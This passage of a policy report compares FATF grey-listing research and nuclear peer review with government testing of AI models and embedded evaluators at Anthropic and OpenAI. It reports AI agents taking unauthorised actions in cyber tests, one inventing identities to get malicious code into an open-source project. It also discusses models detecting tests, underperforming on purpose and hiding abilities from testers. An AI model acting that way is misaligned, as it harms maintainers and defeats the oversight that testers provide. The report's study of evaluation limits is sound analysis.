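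| Study | Sample | What it measured | Estimated effect of grey-listing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kudrle | 38 tax havens, 2000–2007 | Share of offshore banking | Little systematic effect |
| Balakina and colleagues | 126 countries, 2000–2015 | Yearly growth in cross-border bank claims | No consistent effect on the total or on inflows; outflows grew faster |
| Collin and colleagues | Countries on the SWIFT payment network, 2004–2014 | Monthly number of payments | 7–10% fewer payments received |
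| Morse | 39 countries, 2010–2015 | Growth in bank inflows | A reduction of about 15–16% |
| Kida and Paetzold | 81 mostly emerging and developing countries, 2000–2017 | All capital inflows | A fall of 7.6% of quarterly GDP |
| Lagarda and Verastegui | 86 countries, mostly 2005–2022 | Bank and capital inflows | A fall of 1.3–2.6% of quarterly GDP |

Kida and Paetzold started with 2,842 variables that might affect investment, including interest rates, credit ratings and many combinations of them. They used lasso, a statistical method that discards variables that add little to a prediction. They ran it once to find the variables that best predicted capital inflows and again to find those that best predicted grey-listing. Then they estimated the effect of grey-listing in an ordinary regression that controlled for every variable kept in either run. This reduces the risk that researchers will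 choose the controls that give them the answer they want.

Their main estimate covers three quarters before a listing to three quarters after it. A fall of 7.6% of quarterly GDP is about 1.9% of a year's GDP for each quarter it lasts. The margin of error is wide, from 4.6% to 10.5% of quarterly GDP, partly because periods of grey-listing made up only 0.7% of the data. When they looked at just one quarter on either side, the estimate shrank to 4.8%.

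Lagarda and Verastegui tried to separate the effect of the listing from the effect of anticipating it. In one analysis they used machine learning to choose control variables, as Kida and Paetzold had, and measured average flows around the listing. In another they looked for a sudden break in the trend in the quarter when the FATF published its decision. If banks had already reacted fully to the evaluation, there would be no break. They found that inflows dropped by a further 1.2 to 1.4 percentage points of GDP in that quarter.

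Some of the reaction comes earlier. Timing the analysis to earlier announcements gave a somewhat larger estimated effect. Kida and Paetzold had also seen money flowing out of countries a few quarters before they were listed, perhaps because local investors knew the listing was coming.

Anticipation probably does not explain the whole difference between the two headline figures, because Lagarda and Verastegui's averages around the listing include some anticipation too. The two studies also used different countries, years and data. The lower estimates seem the safer guide to the list's own effect, though a break in quarterly data could still reflect another event in the same three months.

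Lagarda and Verastegui attribute the weak results of earlier studies partly to yearly data, which blur a reaction that happens within weeks. That is plausible for the study by Balakina and colleagues, but the range of results also shows how much depends on the choice of data and method. The studies with finer data agree fairly well that inflows fall more than outflows.

Lagarda and Verastegui estimate that inflows recover by only 40 to 70% after a country leaves the grey list, perhaps because banks find it expensive to rebuild relationships they have ended. Even a few years on the list could therefore be a serious matter for a finance minister.

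None of this shows that the lists reduce money laundering. The studies measure money in official channels, and some of the money that left those channels may have moved to informal dealers or cryptocurrencies. Kida and Paetzold found a small rise in unexplained flows when countries were listed, though not enough to account for most of the decline.

### What the penalty does to the review

In the worked example earlier, a penalty made an invitation more convincing by discouraging hosts with something to hide. The FATF's penalty can't do this, because every member has to host an evaluation. It gives governments a reason to fix their faults, but also to hide them or argue about them. How much a good report should reassure a rival depends on which of these a government finds easier.

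The FATF seems to expect arguments, since the country has to prove its case, submits written comments, negotiates in person and makes an opening statement to the plenary. An OSART reviewer who goes over the day's facts with a plant engineer is likely to hear more about what isn't working than an FATF assessor would, because a finance official who was just as frank might cost the country billions.

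A country with 15 weak ratings on the recommendations cannot escape referral but may do so with 14, so a government near this threshold has a strong incentive to lobby for a single rating to be changed from partially to largely compliant, whatever the state of the rest of its system. Auditors in Gujarat reported suspiciously many pollution readings just under the legal limit. Because the FATF publishes its ratings, anyone can check whether countries similarly bunch just below 15 weak ratings.

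Lobbying the plenary should be hard, since a change requires consensus and one unconvinced member can block it. A government would probably do better to lobby the assessors while they are drafting. But the outside reviewers get the country's comments on the first draft, and they could notice if the assessors gave way without good reason. The FATF can also reconsider the report before publishing it if two or more delegations raise the same serious concern after the plenary. These checks make it harder to get a good rating through a private favour, though they would be less useful if most members wanted to protect the same country.

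Another danger is that governments will pass laws only for show. Assessors count only laws that are in force by the end of the visit, so governments have a deadline for enacting something. Azinge-Egbiri and colleagues (2025), cited by Lagarda and Verastegui, argue that listing can trap developing countries in repeated superficial compliance while damaging their economies.

The effectiveness ratings are a sensible answer to this, because a parliament can copy another country's law in a few weeks but the police can't produce years of investigations that quickly. But the ratings are hard on poor countries. According to The Tribune, the FATF's president, Giles Thomson, said in October 2026 that 84% of the outcomes assessed in the least developed countries had received a low rating. At that rate, a typical country in this group would have about nine low ratings out of 11, and six are enough for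 referral. This helps explain why the FATF gives these countries more time, and why it agreed that month to introduce tailored assessments for countries with low capacity.

A rival should therefore be careful about inferring from a grey listing that a country's leaders are concealing something. The country may be on the list because it can't afford enough trained investigators.

### Russia and the politics of listing

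None of the 22 jurisdictions on the grey list in February 2026 was an FATF member in its own right. The members decide who goes on the list, but their absence from it is not clear evidence of favouritism. Most members are rich and can afford better systems, and Turkey and South Africa have both been on the list while they were members.

Automatic thresholds limit favouritism because they base referral on a country's ratings rather than its popularity. Favouritism is easier at the end of the process, where the FATF needs consensus to issue a public statement about a country and one determined member could hold it up for a friend. Terman and Voeten found that governments go easier on their friends in human rights reviews, where much less money is at stake.

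Russia's case shows how hard the result can be to interpret. Russia had joined the FATF after coming off its 2000 list. The FATF suspended Russia's membership in February 2023, following the full-scale invasion of Ukraine a year earlier rather than a new evaluation.

Ukraine wanted the FATF to go beyond suspending Russia and blacklist it. In 2024 the Ukrainian finance ministry cited Russia's partnership treaty with North Korea as a reason, according to Мінфін's *FATF додала Кувейт та Папуа — Нову Гвінею до «сірого» списку* (2026). But in October 2026 Russia was still suspended and on neither the blacklist nor the grey list, according to *FATF*, from the Russian state broadcaster Вести.ru.

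TASS, the Russian state news agency, claimed in *FATF avoids putting Russia on its penalty lists* that the FATF had found "no objective reasons" to blacklist the country. That is possible, but a single friendly government could also have prevented a consensus. An outsider would see the same result either way, so Russia's absence from the lists should do little to reassure anyone who distrusts Russia.

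The European Commission was not reassured, and in 2025 it put Russia on its own list of countries with a high risk of money laundering. Russia's financial intelligence agency stressed that the suspension of Russia's membership in the task force placed no obligations or restrictions on banks. The agency had a point, because banks look at lists of high-risk countries far more than at who may attend the task force's meetings.

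### Trusting a report and using a list

The FATF influences people who have not checked its conclusions. A country's evaluation has usually been available for more than a year before the country joins the grey list, so if bankers were weighing the evidence themselves, most of their reaction should come before the listing. Lagarda and Verastegui found a further drop at the listing, which suggests that many respond to the label.

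Some of that response may still be reasonable. A listing adds the news that the country did not fix its problems in time, and thousands of banks would waste effort by repeating the assessors' work. But a bank doesn't have to believe the FATF to act on the list. A compliance officer who thinks a country is safe may still avoid it, because if anything went wrong there, a regulator would ask why the bank had ignored a public warning.

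Rival governments have less reason to defer to the FATF, and the European Commission's separate treatment of Russia suggests that at least some don't. The report on the United States could be a better test if it is favourable. A Chinese official who distrusts Washington could reasonably trust it to some extent, since the assessors came from other countries, used standards that the United States had not chosen for the review, and had heard from governments with their own experience of American cooperation. The official would have less reason to trust it on anything that American agencies wanted to conceal.

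Compulsory evaluation stops a government from avoiding review, but it does not make a hidden fault much easier to find, because the assessors still work mostly from meetings and from documents that the government provides. They can easily find a missing law or a shortage of prosecutions, which are hard to disguise. But a government that secretly protected a few launderers could still give the assessors accurate statistics on everyone else.

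### What another field would have to copy

The obligation to be reviewed is the most useful feature for a rival, because it removes most of the self-selection that weakens an OSART mission. But countries accept the obligation because those that stay out also face penalties. Without these penalties, the countries with the worst systems would have the strongest reason not to join.

Publication has to be just as hard to avoid. Outsiders need the bad reports as well as the good ones, on a predictable date, with ratings they can compare. Known thresholds also help outsiders see whether the FATF has treated two countries with similar ratings differently.

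The third-party users would be the hardest feature to reproduce. Banks heed the FATF because they could lose money or be punished if they ignore it, and they can usually take their business elsewhere. Few people outside the nuclear industry have similar stakes and choices with a particular reactor, and proposals to copy the model for AI would have to find an equivalent to the banks.

Even with these features, the penalty might not work on a great power. Lagarda and Verastegui found that the losses fell mainly on emerging and developing economies, especially those that depend heavily on trade and foreign capital. Kida and Paetzold left China out of their analysis, partly because of its size. Banks lose little by dropping a small country's accounts, but they would find it much harder to give up their business with China or the United States.

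## Government institutes testing AI models that developers choose to share

The British and American AI institutes test a model before its release only if the developer agrees, much as the IAEA sends an OSART mission only when a state asks for one. Neither institute has anything like the FATF's grey list. Even the developer's agreement was not enough in autumn 2026, when the White House reportedly asked two American companies to withhold their newest models from the British testers.

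### What developers hand over

Britain set up its institute, AISI, in November 2023. Rowe reports in *MPs on AI* that a committee of MPs found in 2024 that some developers had not let the institute test their models before release, despite an agreement at a summit the previous November. The committee wanted the government to name any that had refused. Naming them would have helped outsiders tell a refusal from a test with unpublished results.

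AISI had tested more than 30 models by October 2025, some before release and some after, according to a minister's answer in Parallel Parliament's *Artificial Intelligence* (2025). By July 2026 it was getting early access to the main recent models from Google DeepMind, Anthropic and OpenAI, according to eWeek's *UK Weighs Statutory AI Pre-Deployment Testing Amid Agent Security Incidents* (2026).

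The American institute, CAISI, is part of the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST). It was already working with OpenAI and Anthropic when Google, Microsoft and xAI agreed to testing before release, which brought the total to five developers by May 2026. Cybersecurity Dive reports that officials from across the US government can take part, sometimes in classified settings, and that NIST hoped the work would lead to "voluntary product improvements". It was unclear what standards CAISI would apply. Devin Lynch, a former White House cyber official, said CAISI should publish what it is testing for, "not just who it's testing with". NIST's press release about the agreements later disappeared from its website.

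The testers get more access than customers do. A commercial model usually comes with classifiers, separate programs that block dangerous requests. The institutes often test with these switched off, to find out what the model could do for someone who got around them. Anthropic and OpenAI have also given AISI non-public tools and details of their safeguards, according to AISI's *How we’re working with frontier AI developers to improve model security*.

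AISI's *Early lessons from evaluating frontier AI systems* lists what the institute tests for, including help with chemical, biological and cyber attacks, the ability to carry out long tasks without a person, effects on people's beliefs, and weak safeguards. AISI chose these subjects itself. A developer decides which model to share but doesn't choose the questions, whereas Belarus did choose them for the IAEA's site mission.

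The same post describes three levels of testing, which AISI called an ideal it was still working towards:

- Automated tests take a few days and cover many subjects.
- If those tests produce something worrying or surprising, staff spend one or two weeks trying harder to draw out the model's abilities and looking closely at individual successes and failures.
- If the model still looks like a large advance or a serious concern, specialists probe it for several weeks. They may also run a trial to see whether people do a dangerous task better with the model than with an internet search.

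The institute tells the developer about weaknesses so that the developer can fix them, and it tells its government about the risks. It publishes only some of its findings. In 2025, for example, AISI measured how far freely downloadable models lagged behind the best commercial ones at hacking, but it did not publish an analysis of the subject until *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* in July 2026.

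### Faults found and fixed

There is fairly good evidence that the testing improves models. Cavanaugh and Camilleri (2026), in *Britain’s AI Assurance Approach Needs a Second Act*, credit AISI with finding dozens of vulnerabilities in pre-release tests, citing its parent department's annual report. AISI says that it and CAISI work with Anthropic and OpenAI to find and fix weaknesses. But these accounts all come from people involved in the work, and an outsider can't tell from a count of vulnerabilities how serious they were or how many the developers fixed.

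AISI has also reported bad behaviour by models from companies it depends on for access. Over four days in July 2026 it ran 122 cyber tests using agents, AI systems that carry out tasks by themselves with tools such as a web browser. eWeek reports that in ten of these runs the agents took 19 actions that nobody had authorised. Anthropic's Mythos 5 took 17 of them and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol took the other two. In the worst case, an agent tried to slip malicious code into a real open-source project. It researched the project's maintainers, invented online identities and tried to persuade one maintainer to approve the code. The attempt failed, and AISI found no resulting harm.

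The tests were unlike normal use, since AISI had given the agents internet access and switched off the companies' cyber classifiers. The episode also reflects badly on AISI's precautions, because its agents reached real people. But a reviewer too friendly with the companies it tests would have been tempted to keep quiet about it, so AISI's disclosure is a reason to trust its favourable results more.

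### What a clean result leaves open

In its early post, AISI said the science was too new for outside tests to certify that a model is safe. One reason is that a test can miss an ability the model has.

In July 2026 the two institutes gave Kimi K3, a Chinese model, ten attempts at a simulated attack on a company's network, and it succeeded once. If its true success rate is one in ten, there was about a 35% chance that all ten attempts would fail, and the testers might then have concluded that it could not carry out the attack. A determined criminal could make far more attempts. According to AISI's figures for an earlier Anthropic model, Opus 4.6, one full-length attempt costs roughly $85. At that price, a thousand attempts would cost about $85,000.

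The testers may also fail to bring out a model's full abilities. People can make a model more capable after its release by giving it better instructions, extra training or new software tools. AISI wrote that it had "a long way to go" before it could claim to get close to what a well-motivated user might achieve. Performance also varies a lot between types of hacking, so a poor score on one type is weak evidence about the others.

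The three levels of testing can make an oversight worse, because if the quick tests miss a dangerous ability, the specialists who might have found it may never look for it. AISI recognised this problem and said it was an open question how far the quick tests could substitute for the slow ones.

Rare misconduct is even easier to miss than a rare ability. Unauthorised actions turned up in about 8% of the runs in July, so a tester with time for only 20 similar runs would have had an 18% chance of seeing none. If agents misbehaved in one run in a thousand, even a test of 122 runs would have a nearly 90% chance of missing it. A company whose agents did a million tasks a day would still have about a thousand such cases each day.

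These calculations assume that a model behaves the same way in a test as in ordinary use, but a model that recognised a test might behave differently. It could refuse a request because the situation looked artificial, or do badly at a task it could manage elsewhere, and repeating the test would only repeat the error. INPO's reviewers faced a similar problem at Peach Bottom, but they knew what kind of behaviour people avoid when watched. With a model, it may be hard to tell which details let it recognise the test. AISI's early post treated a related problem, the deliberate manipulation of models to fail particular tests, as a concern for the future.

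A dishonest developer could exploit that weakness by training a model to do badly on the tests the developer expects. It could also share a safer version than the one it uses internally, or change the model after the tests. AISI's record therefore gives a rival some reassurance that the testers would report any fault they found, but much less reassurance that they would find the faults in a model.

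Testing AI models has an advantage over reviewing nuclear plants, because researchers could measure how often a host that is hiding something passes. They could plant a hidden ability in a model, give the model to testers who don't know what to look for, and count how often the testers find it. Nobody can safely test an OSART team this way, because it would require planting a serious defect in a working reactor.

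### The White House request and the return of access

Before the autumn of 2026, the US government had already blocked Anthropic from releasing its latest models to any foreign national, according to Business Standard's *Donald Trump tells OpenAI, Anthropic to withhold models from UK agency*. In July the Science, Innovation and Technology Committee warned in *Government must set out strategy to achieve sovereign AI capabilities* that partners could cut off Britain's access to critical technology on a whim.

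In September AISI's director, Henry de Zoete, acknowledged in a letter to a parliamentary committee that the institute did not have Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5.1. Mint's *White House wants US government review of OpenAI, Anthropic’s new AI models* reports that Anthropic had described the model as "only available to a set of U.S. organizations". The Greek news site Enikos reports in *Ο Λευκός Οίκος ζήτησε από τις OpenAI και Anthropic να μην διαθέσουν* that the company also said it was working with the US government to extend access to more partners, including foreign ones. De Zoete added that AISI had tested OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra before release, so the institute had not lost early access altogether.

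CNA's *White House asks OpenAI, Anthropic to hold models from British testers* cites a Politico report of 24 September that the White House's Office of the National Cyber Director had asked the two companies to hold new models back from the British testers until the US government had reviewed them. A senior American official told Politico that the government wanted to make sure US systems were secure first. This reason is plausible, since a model that is very good at finding software flaws might expose American networks before anyone had repaired them.

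A British official confirmed the story to Bloomberg. The official described this as the policy for "every new frontier model", but Bloomberg treated it as a change. The timing was awkward for the British prime minister, Andy Burnham, who had spent the week at the United Nations proposing a leading role for AISI in AI safety.

On 12 October Kanishka Narayan, Britain's AI minister, announced that AISI was testing the latest models again. Narayan had lobbied for the change, according to a Telegraph report cited by NDTV Profit. Cavanaugh and Camilleri write that access returned after 17 days. They appear to count from the Politico report, when AISI was already without Mythos 5.1.

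It is also unclear how much access AISI regained. Narayan named Google's Gemini 4 Argon, but the reported request had concerned OpenAI and Anthropic. The Indian Express reports that the announcement did not specify all the models under test, and that ministers had never confirmed a loss of access to any model beyond the one from Anthropic. When journalists asked whether the arrangement would last, Narayan said he was very confident that AISI would be able to test the latest models, but added that a country relying on someone else's technology has to be "clear-eyed about the permanence of any outcome".

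### When the host's government can also refuse

AISI's early access therefore depends on permission from both the developer and the developer's government. The White House seems to have withheld its permission without a formal ban. Enikos, citing Politico, reported that the companies had to choose between keeping their models from AISI and risking the Trump administration's displeasure, and that Anthropic appeared to have complied with the request.

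This makes a missing test harder to interpret. If AISI has not tested a new model, the developer may have something to hide, or it may be doing what the US government asked. As in Dye's model, the innocent explanation makes a dishonest developer harder to identify.

A report by Britain's AISI that embarrassed an American company might now annoy the White House as well, and either the company or the White House could end the institute's early access. There is no evidence that AISI has softened a finding for this reason. But its report on the July tests came out before the dispute, so it isn't evidence of how the institute behaves under the new pressure.

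Cavanaugh and Camilleri think AISI could act as an honest broker because it doesn't belong to either AI superpower. That may persuade a country such as Brazil or Indonesia. A Chinese official would probably notice that AISI tests models jointly with CAISI and that American officials can interrupt AISI's access to American models. The official might still trust a British finding more than an American one, but not as much as one from a tester Washington couldn't cut off.

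If Britain lost access to American models again, a smaller institute in the developers' own country would do most of the government testing of them. WSOC-TV's *UK's Burnham warns the world is at an AI tipping point* (2026), an Associated Press story, gives the American institute's name as the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence and its budget as about $10 million a year. That is roughly one-eighth of AISI's budget.

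### Moves towards a legal right to test

The obvious remedy for Britain is a law that lets the government inspect AI models without an invitation from the developer. The government resisted this for most of 2026. In an answer on 28 April, recorded in Parallel Parliament's *Artificial Intelligence* (2026), Narayan told Parliament that the vast majority of AI systems should be regulated "at the point of use", meaning that existing regulators, such as those for medicine or banking, would each deal with AI in their own field. By August he was defending voluntary testing without ruling out a law.

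Pressure grew in September, when a joint committee of MPs and peers pointed out that AISI had no statutory power. ITPro's *Human rights committee calls for new AI safety law* reports the committee's conclusion that British regulators could not test an AI system before release or stop its release if it posed unacceptable risks.

In his October speech Narayan announced amendments to the Cyber Security and Resilience Bill, which is meant to protect essential services. Infosecurity Magazine reports that the amendments would cover serious AI incidents and near misses. Smith (2026), in *Britain is quietly seeking powers over foreign AI firms*, describes a much broader clause, which the government tabled late in the Bill's passage. On her reading, ministers would have wide discretion to inspect AI companies anywhere in the world, test their systems, require them to run their own tests and penalise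 those that refused. The law could apply to a developer if, for example, a British energy company used its model. Smith opposes the clause, so she may have interpreted it as broadly as possible.

The Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee's *Guardrails for growth* (2026), published on 18 November, made the most detailed case for legal powers. It listed ten gaps in Britain's safeguards, including the lack of statutory powers to access models and of independent verification of developers' safety claims. Developers had told the committee that they would not release an unsafe model. But according to the Society for Computers & Law's summary of the report, *House of Commons Select Committee calls for an AI Safety and Security*, companies set different thresholds for what counts as unsafe and judge for themselves whether they have met them.

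The committee wants a dedicated AI Safety and Security Bill in the next parliamentary session. Developers of designated high-risk systems would have to support their safety claims with evidence and give independent evaluators meaningful access. The evaluators would reassess a system if its abilities, safeguards or uses changed materially, which would make it harder for a developer to share one version and release another. A new regulator, separate from AISI, could pause risky training, delay or prohibit a release, and suspend a service.

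Keeping the regulator separate from AISI is sensible, and the NRC and INPO divided their work in a similar way. AISI could keep helping developers fix their models while the regulator made the decisions that developers feared. But this would not remove the conflict, because the committee also wants AISI's technical evidence to inform the limits that the regulator enforces, and a developer would know this when deciding how much to tell AISI.

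A British law would still have limited force in California. The regulator could threaten to keep a model off the British market, which might persuade a company that wanted British customers. The threat would have little effect with a model like Mythos 5.1, which Anthropic was not offering to British customers. Parliament also could not require the White House to approve a transfer. If an American company received a British order to share a model and an American request not to, it would most likely obey the American government.

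### The case for staying voluntary

Smith's main argument against compulsion is that Britain needs American models more than their makers need Britain. Defenders have to find software flaws as fast as attackers do, so a delay in getting the best models could make the country less secure. She cites research by the Centre for the Governance of AI, which found that, compared with the United States, developers had delayed or withheld 7% of model releases in Britain and 11% in the European Union.

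Those figures only partly support her. Britain had no compulsory testing of models, so something else must have caused the delays behind its 7%. The EU regulates technology more strictly, and the gap of four percentage points may roughly indicate the effect of stricter rules, but that would include rules that have nothing to do with testing.

A stronger argument for voluntary testing is that it encourages candour. Anthropic and OpenAI gave AISI unpublished details of their safeguards, which it could use to find weaknesses faster. If a regulator could block a release, a company would have reason to hand over only what the law required and to have its lawyers check it first. INPO defended the secrecy of its reviews on similar grounds.

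Voluntary testing also lets the institutes change their methods quickly. A law would have to say what counts as a test, which is difficult partly because, as eWeek points out, evaluators might need to examine only the underlying model, or also the tools, passwords and internet access that let an agent act. Testing the model together with its tools and access is much closer to how the July agents got into trouble, but that setup changes with every customer.

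Those arguments about improvement are good, and may well justify keeping AISI's own work voluntary. But voluntary testing gives little assurance to a rival or anyone else who wants it, because a developer can still decline to share the model that worries them. At the end of November Burnham was still asking companies to cooperate and offering AISI's help with independent evaluation, according to 10 Downing Street's *We need to draw a line in the sand*. He also offered the institute's expertise to other countries.

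### Chinese models and testing without an invitation

Some developers publish a model's weights, the numbers it learns in training that determine how it responds. Anyone with enough computing power can then run the model privately, without the developer's permission. AISI has tested two such Chinese models, GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4-Pro, without using the developers' servers. It found that they hacked about as well as the best closed models (those whose weights are secret) released four to seven months earlier. For most of 2025, the gap had been six to ten months.

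The Chinese company Moonshot AI released Kimi K3 on 16 July 2026 but planned to publish the weights later that month. The British and American institutes published a joint assessment on 23 July, before the weights were available. CAISI (2026) says that "the specifics of Kimi K3's hosting setup" limited the institutes to a selection of cyber tests. The way the developer or another company hosted the model therefore affected what the testers could do, even though the model was already in public use.

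The simulated attack on a company network has 32 steps and would take a human expert about 20 hours. The other main test measures how far a model gets in exploiting 41 known flaws in the software that runs web pages in the Chrome browser.

| | Kimi K3 | Most capable US models, on average | GLM-5.2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Steps completed in the network attack | 17 | 28.5 | 11 |
| Score on the browser flaws | 32% | 76% | 24% |
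| Flaws exploited to take full control | 0 of 41 | 20 of 41 | 0 of 41 |

*Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by a wide margin*, published by The Decoder, reports that the American models averaged 76% and that GLM-5.2 did not take full control in any case. The institutes switched off the American models' safeguards for the comparison. Kimi K3's safeguards did not stop it from attempting the attacks.

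If a Chinese reader suspects two Western governments of making a Chinese model look weak or dangerous, a laboratory in Shanghai could check the browser test results itself without asking anyone. The test is public, and Moonshot has since published the model's weights, as The Decoder's *Moonshot AI releases Kimi K3 open weights and infrastructure* reports. AISI said it would test Kimi K3 on the same basis as the earlier Chinese models once the weights were out.

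Publishing a model's weights solves several problems with invited review. The developer can't choose the questions, limit the time, read a draft or end the testing. Testers can try the model thousands of times, train it further to draw out hidden abilities, and test it again a year later with better methods. They may still miss behaviour that only an unusual request would trigger, but a second team can look for it in exactly the same model.

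They learn much less about the developer. The weights don't show what safety tests Moonshot ran, whether it ignored a bad result, how well it guards its computers or how it deals with customers who misuse its service. The Decoder suggests that Moonshot may have trained Kimi K3 partly on a more capable model's answers (a method called distillation), because Kimi K3 does worse on some tests than its scores on popular benchmarks would suggest. That is a reasonable guess, but the gap could have other causes, and finding out would probably require records that only the company has.

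Published weights also reveal nothing about a company's unpublished models, so even a thorough test of a public model does little to reassure a rival that fears a secret military system. The host still chooses which models outsiders can examine, though it no longer controls how closely they examine them.

Publishing weights also creates risks that an OSART mission does not. AISI warns that people can remove an open model's safeguards and run copies where nobody can monitor them, and that the developer can never withdraw the model. A company that published a highly capable hacking model to reassure a foreign government would also be making it available to criminals.

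## Outside evaluators working inside AI companies

An outside evaluator working inside an AI company can see much more than an institute like AISI, which mostly tests the models a developer sends it. The evaluator can ask how staff trained a model, read records of what it did in internal use and hear what worries the engineers. The closest nuclear parallel is the General Electric engineers who caught operators sleeping at the Peach Bottom plant.

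Those engineers could report what they knew to a regulator that could close the plant. Evaluators inside AI companies have mainly the rights their agreements give them, and they negotiated the most important of these in autumn 2026.

### What the companies promised in September

On 12 September Dario Amodei of Anthropic published an essay urging AI developers to slow down. He wanted outside evaluators to be free to publish their key findings "without editorial control", according to Reuters. Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, promised the same day to follow Anthropic in opening up to evaluators. He offered them "employee-like access" to internal systems, according to Boise State Public Radio's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026). Days later OpenAI added that the evaluators should have "editorial independence".

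At the end of the month, President Trump and leading AI executives signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. The one-page accord lists independent evaluation as one of four safety measures but doesn't specify how to carry it out. Trump called the accord "morally binding", which doesn't give evaluators any terms they can enforce.

Researchers had already tried to fill in the details. AI Evaluator Forum's *Minimum Conditions for Embedding Evaluators* (2026), an open letter of 18 September, soon had more than 200 signatories, including the Nobel laureate Geoffrey Hinton. They want at least the following:

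- Evaluators keep full editorial control. No AI company owns them, does other significant business with them or makes payment depend on what they find.
- Each company embeds several organisations with different expertise and lets them say where they disagree with one another or with its staff.
- Evaluators disclose their methods, their findings and the terms of their access, and can speak to the company's board directly. The company may redact text only for a limited time and only to protect critical interests, such as security, privacy or intellectual property.
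- The company does not retaliate against evaluators for unflattering conclusions, and their funding is safe if they reach some.
- Evaluators get the same access as senior employees who do comparable work, including private conversations with staff.

These conditions deal with most of the ways a company could pressure an evaluator once the work has begun. Unlike the Gujarat reform, they let the company choose its evaluator. Some of the signatories work for organisations that would get the access, including METR, SecureBio and Transluce, so they had an interest in how the companies responded. But most of what they asked for would make their own work easier for outsiders to check.

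### The argument over publication

The companies wanted tighter limits in private. Two people familiar with the talks told Reuters that as late as 5 October both Anthropic and OpenAI were seeking strict control over what evaluators could publish. The companies feared that evaluators might take trade secrets to a competitor. They discussed having employees watch the evaluators at work, and barring anyone embedded at one developer from working at another at the same time. Such a ban would protect secrets but also leave each evaluator dependent on a single company for access.

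By 8 October Anthropic had become more flexible with some evaluators, according to one of the two. Anthropic replied that the account did not accurately describe all its discussions. It said that familiar evaluators controlled their own methods, conclusions and publications, but that it reserved the right to comment on and approve reports by new ones. OpenAI denied seeking approval over the full text of reports. It said it normally redacts confidential information and that evaluators can disclose whether it made major redactions.

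Reuters relied partly on anonymous sources, but it had also seen a contract of a kind already in use. Such contracts can bar an evaluation firm from publishing confidential information without the developer's consent. But the same fact can be both a trade secret and evidence of danger. For example, if a company has found a way to train models twice as fast, both its competitors and anyone trying to judge how soon those models will be dangerous would like to know how.

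### Anthropic's three tiers

Anthropic announced its terms on 15 October. Reuters describes three tiers of access:

- Evaluators in the lowest tier investigate narrow questions and need Anthropic's approval to publish. SecureBio, a biosecurity nonprofit, is in this tier and is reviewing the chapter on chemical and biological weapons in Anthropic's August risk report.
- Evaluators in the middle tier get more information and can publish without approval. Anthropic can still redact their reports, but they may challenge the redactions publicly.
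- Evaluators in the top tier have similar publication rights and also get employee-like access. METR (Model Evaluation and Threat Research), a nonprofit based in Berkeley, California, is the only one there so far.

Six METR staff have Anthropic computers, office space and roughly the same access to internal systems as the company's own risk assessment teams. Customer data, legally privileged material and model architecture are off limits. Otherwise, Anthropic employees may talk to METR as they would to a colleague working on the same risks, according to Infobae's *Anthropic concede a una ONG acceso de empleado* (2026).

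Anthropic cannot veto what METR publishes about Anthropic's risks, incidents and practices. It can require redactions, but only in narrow categories that it defined beforehand. METR can then say whether it thinks a redaction was justified, as long as it doesn't reveal the redacted text.

If METR used its right to complain, a distrustful reader would at least learn that something important was missing. But METR would be complaining about a company whose goodwill it needs.

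Infobae reports that Anthropic compared its arrangement with METR to banking supervision, in which regulators station examiners inside the largest banks. The comparison overstates METR's independence, because a bank can't choose or dismiss its examiners, whereas Anthropic chose METR and no law requires it to keep METR there.

### OpenAI's four agreements

OpenAI announced its own agreements with four organisations on 16 November. *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* (Mowshowitz, 2026), a commentary by a writer who follows the industry closely, quotes many of the terms.

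Apollo Research will have six people at OpenAI for four months, studying whether models could covertly work against their developers and whether anyone would notice. It will publish two reports. OpenAI can ask Apollo to remove confidential information, including the evidence behind a conclusion, but it can't ask for a finding to be removed simply because it is unfavourable. Apollo may explain how the redactions affect its conclusions and the reader's ability to judge them.

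METR will look for misbehaviour in OpenAI's largest run of reinforcement learning, a type of training that rewards a model for doing well, and can set its own priorities within that run. In October, METR had proposed a broader scope, writing that evaluators would ideally have roughly the access to code and infrastructure that an employee has. OpenAI conceded in a footnote that the agreed scope was "less expansive", according to Mother Jones' *OpenAI's "independent assessment" doesn't look independent at all* (2026).

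Transluce will examine OpenAI's own tests of whether its models behave as intended, to see what the tests miss. It can use only models, documents and researchers that OpenAI has approved in advance.

Goodfire, which studies the inner workings of models, will help OpenAI monitor and debug training. OpenAI describes its own researchers as the "primary audience", though Goodfire will publish some of what it learns. Mowshowitz thinks this looks a lot like contract work. He also mentions a report that OpenAI considered buying Goodfire for over $5 billion and Goodfire declined. The work may well make OpenAI's models safer, but OpenAI itself comes close to describing it as a way to improve its own practice, and a rival should not count it as assurance.

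The table compares the main terms at both companies. A dash means that the published accounts give no answer.

| | Who chose the evaluator | Who decides the scope | When it ends | What the company can hold back |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| METR at Anthropic | Anthropic | METR chooses its methods and criteria, but three kinds of material are off limits | – | Text in narrow categories defined beforehand |
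| SecureBio at Anthropic | Anthropic | Limited to one chapter of a risk report | When the review is done | The whole report, since Anthropic must approve it |
| Apollo at OpenAI | OpenAI | Limited to four claims about covert misbehaviour | After four months | Confidential information, including evidence |
| METR at OpenAI | OpenAI | OpenAI and METR agreed on one training run, within which METR sets priorities | – | – |
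| Transluce at OpenAI | OpenAI | Limited to OpenAI's own tests and approved material | – | – |
| Goodfire at OpenAI | OpenAI | Limited to monitoring and debugging of training | – | – |

The company chose the evaluator in every case. According to Mother Jones, OpenAI can often also approve each member of the team. The magazine is not a neutral critic, because its parent organisation has sued OpenAI, but some of the most restrictive terms it reports come from the evaluators' own announcements.

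Because Apollo's stay at OpenAI has a fixed length, OpenAI could postpone something awkward until the team leaves, but people would notice if the company ended the visit early. If METR's stay at Anthropic really has no end date, Anthropic would find it harder to delay things until METR leaves, but METR must keep the company's goodwill for as long as it wants to stay.

Mowshowitz welcomes OpenAI's agreements because the company signed them voluntarily, but concludes that they fall short of Altman's promise. OpenAI linked the agreements to the White House Accord and did not mention the promise. The Accord is so vague that almost any outside assessment would satisfy it. OpenAI told Boise State Public Radio that embedded evaluation has no standards yet and that it expects to deepen these relationships.

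### What employees may tell an evaluator

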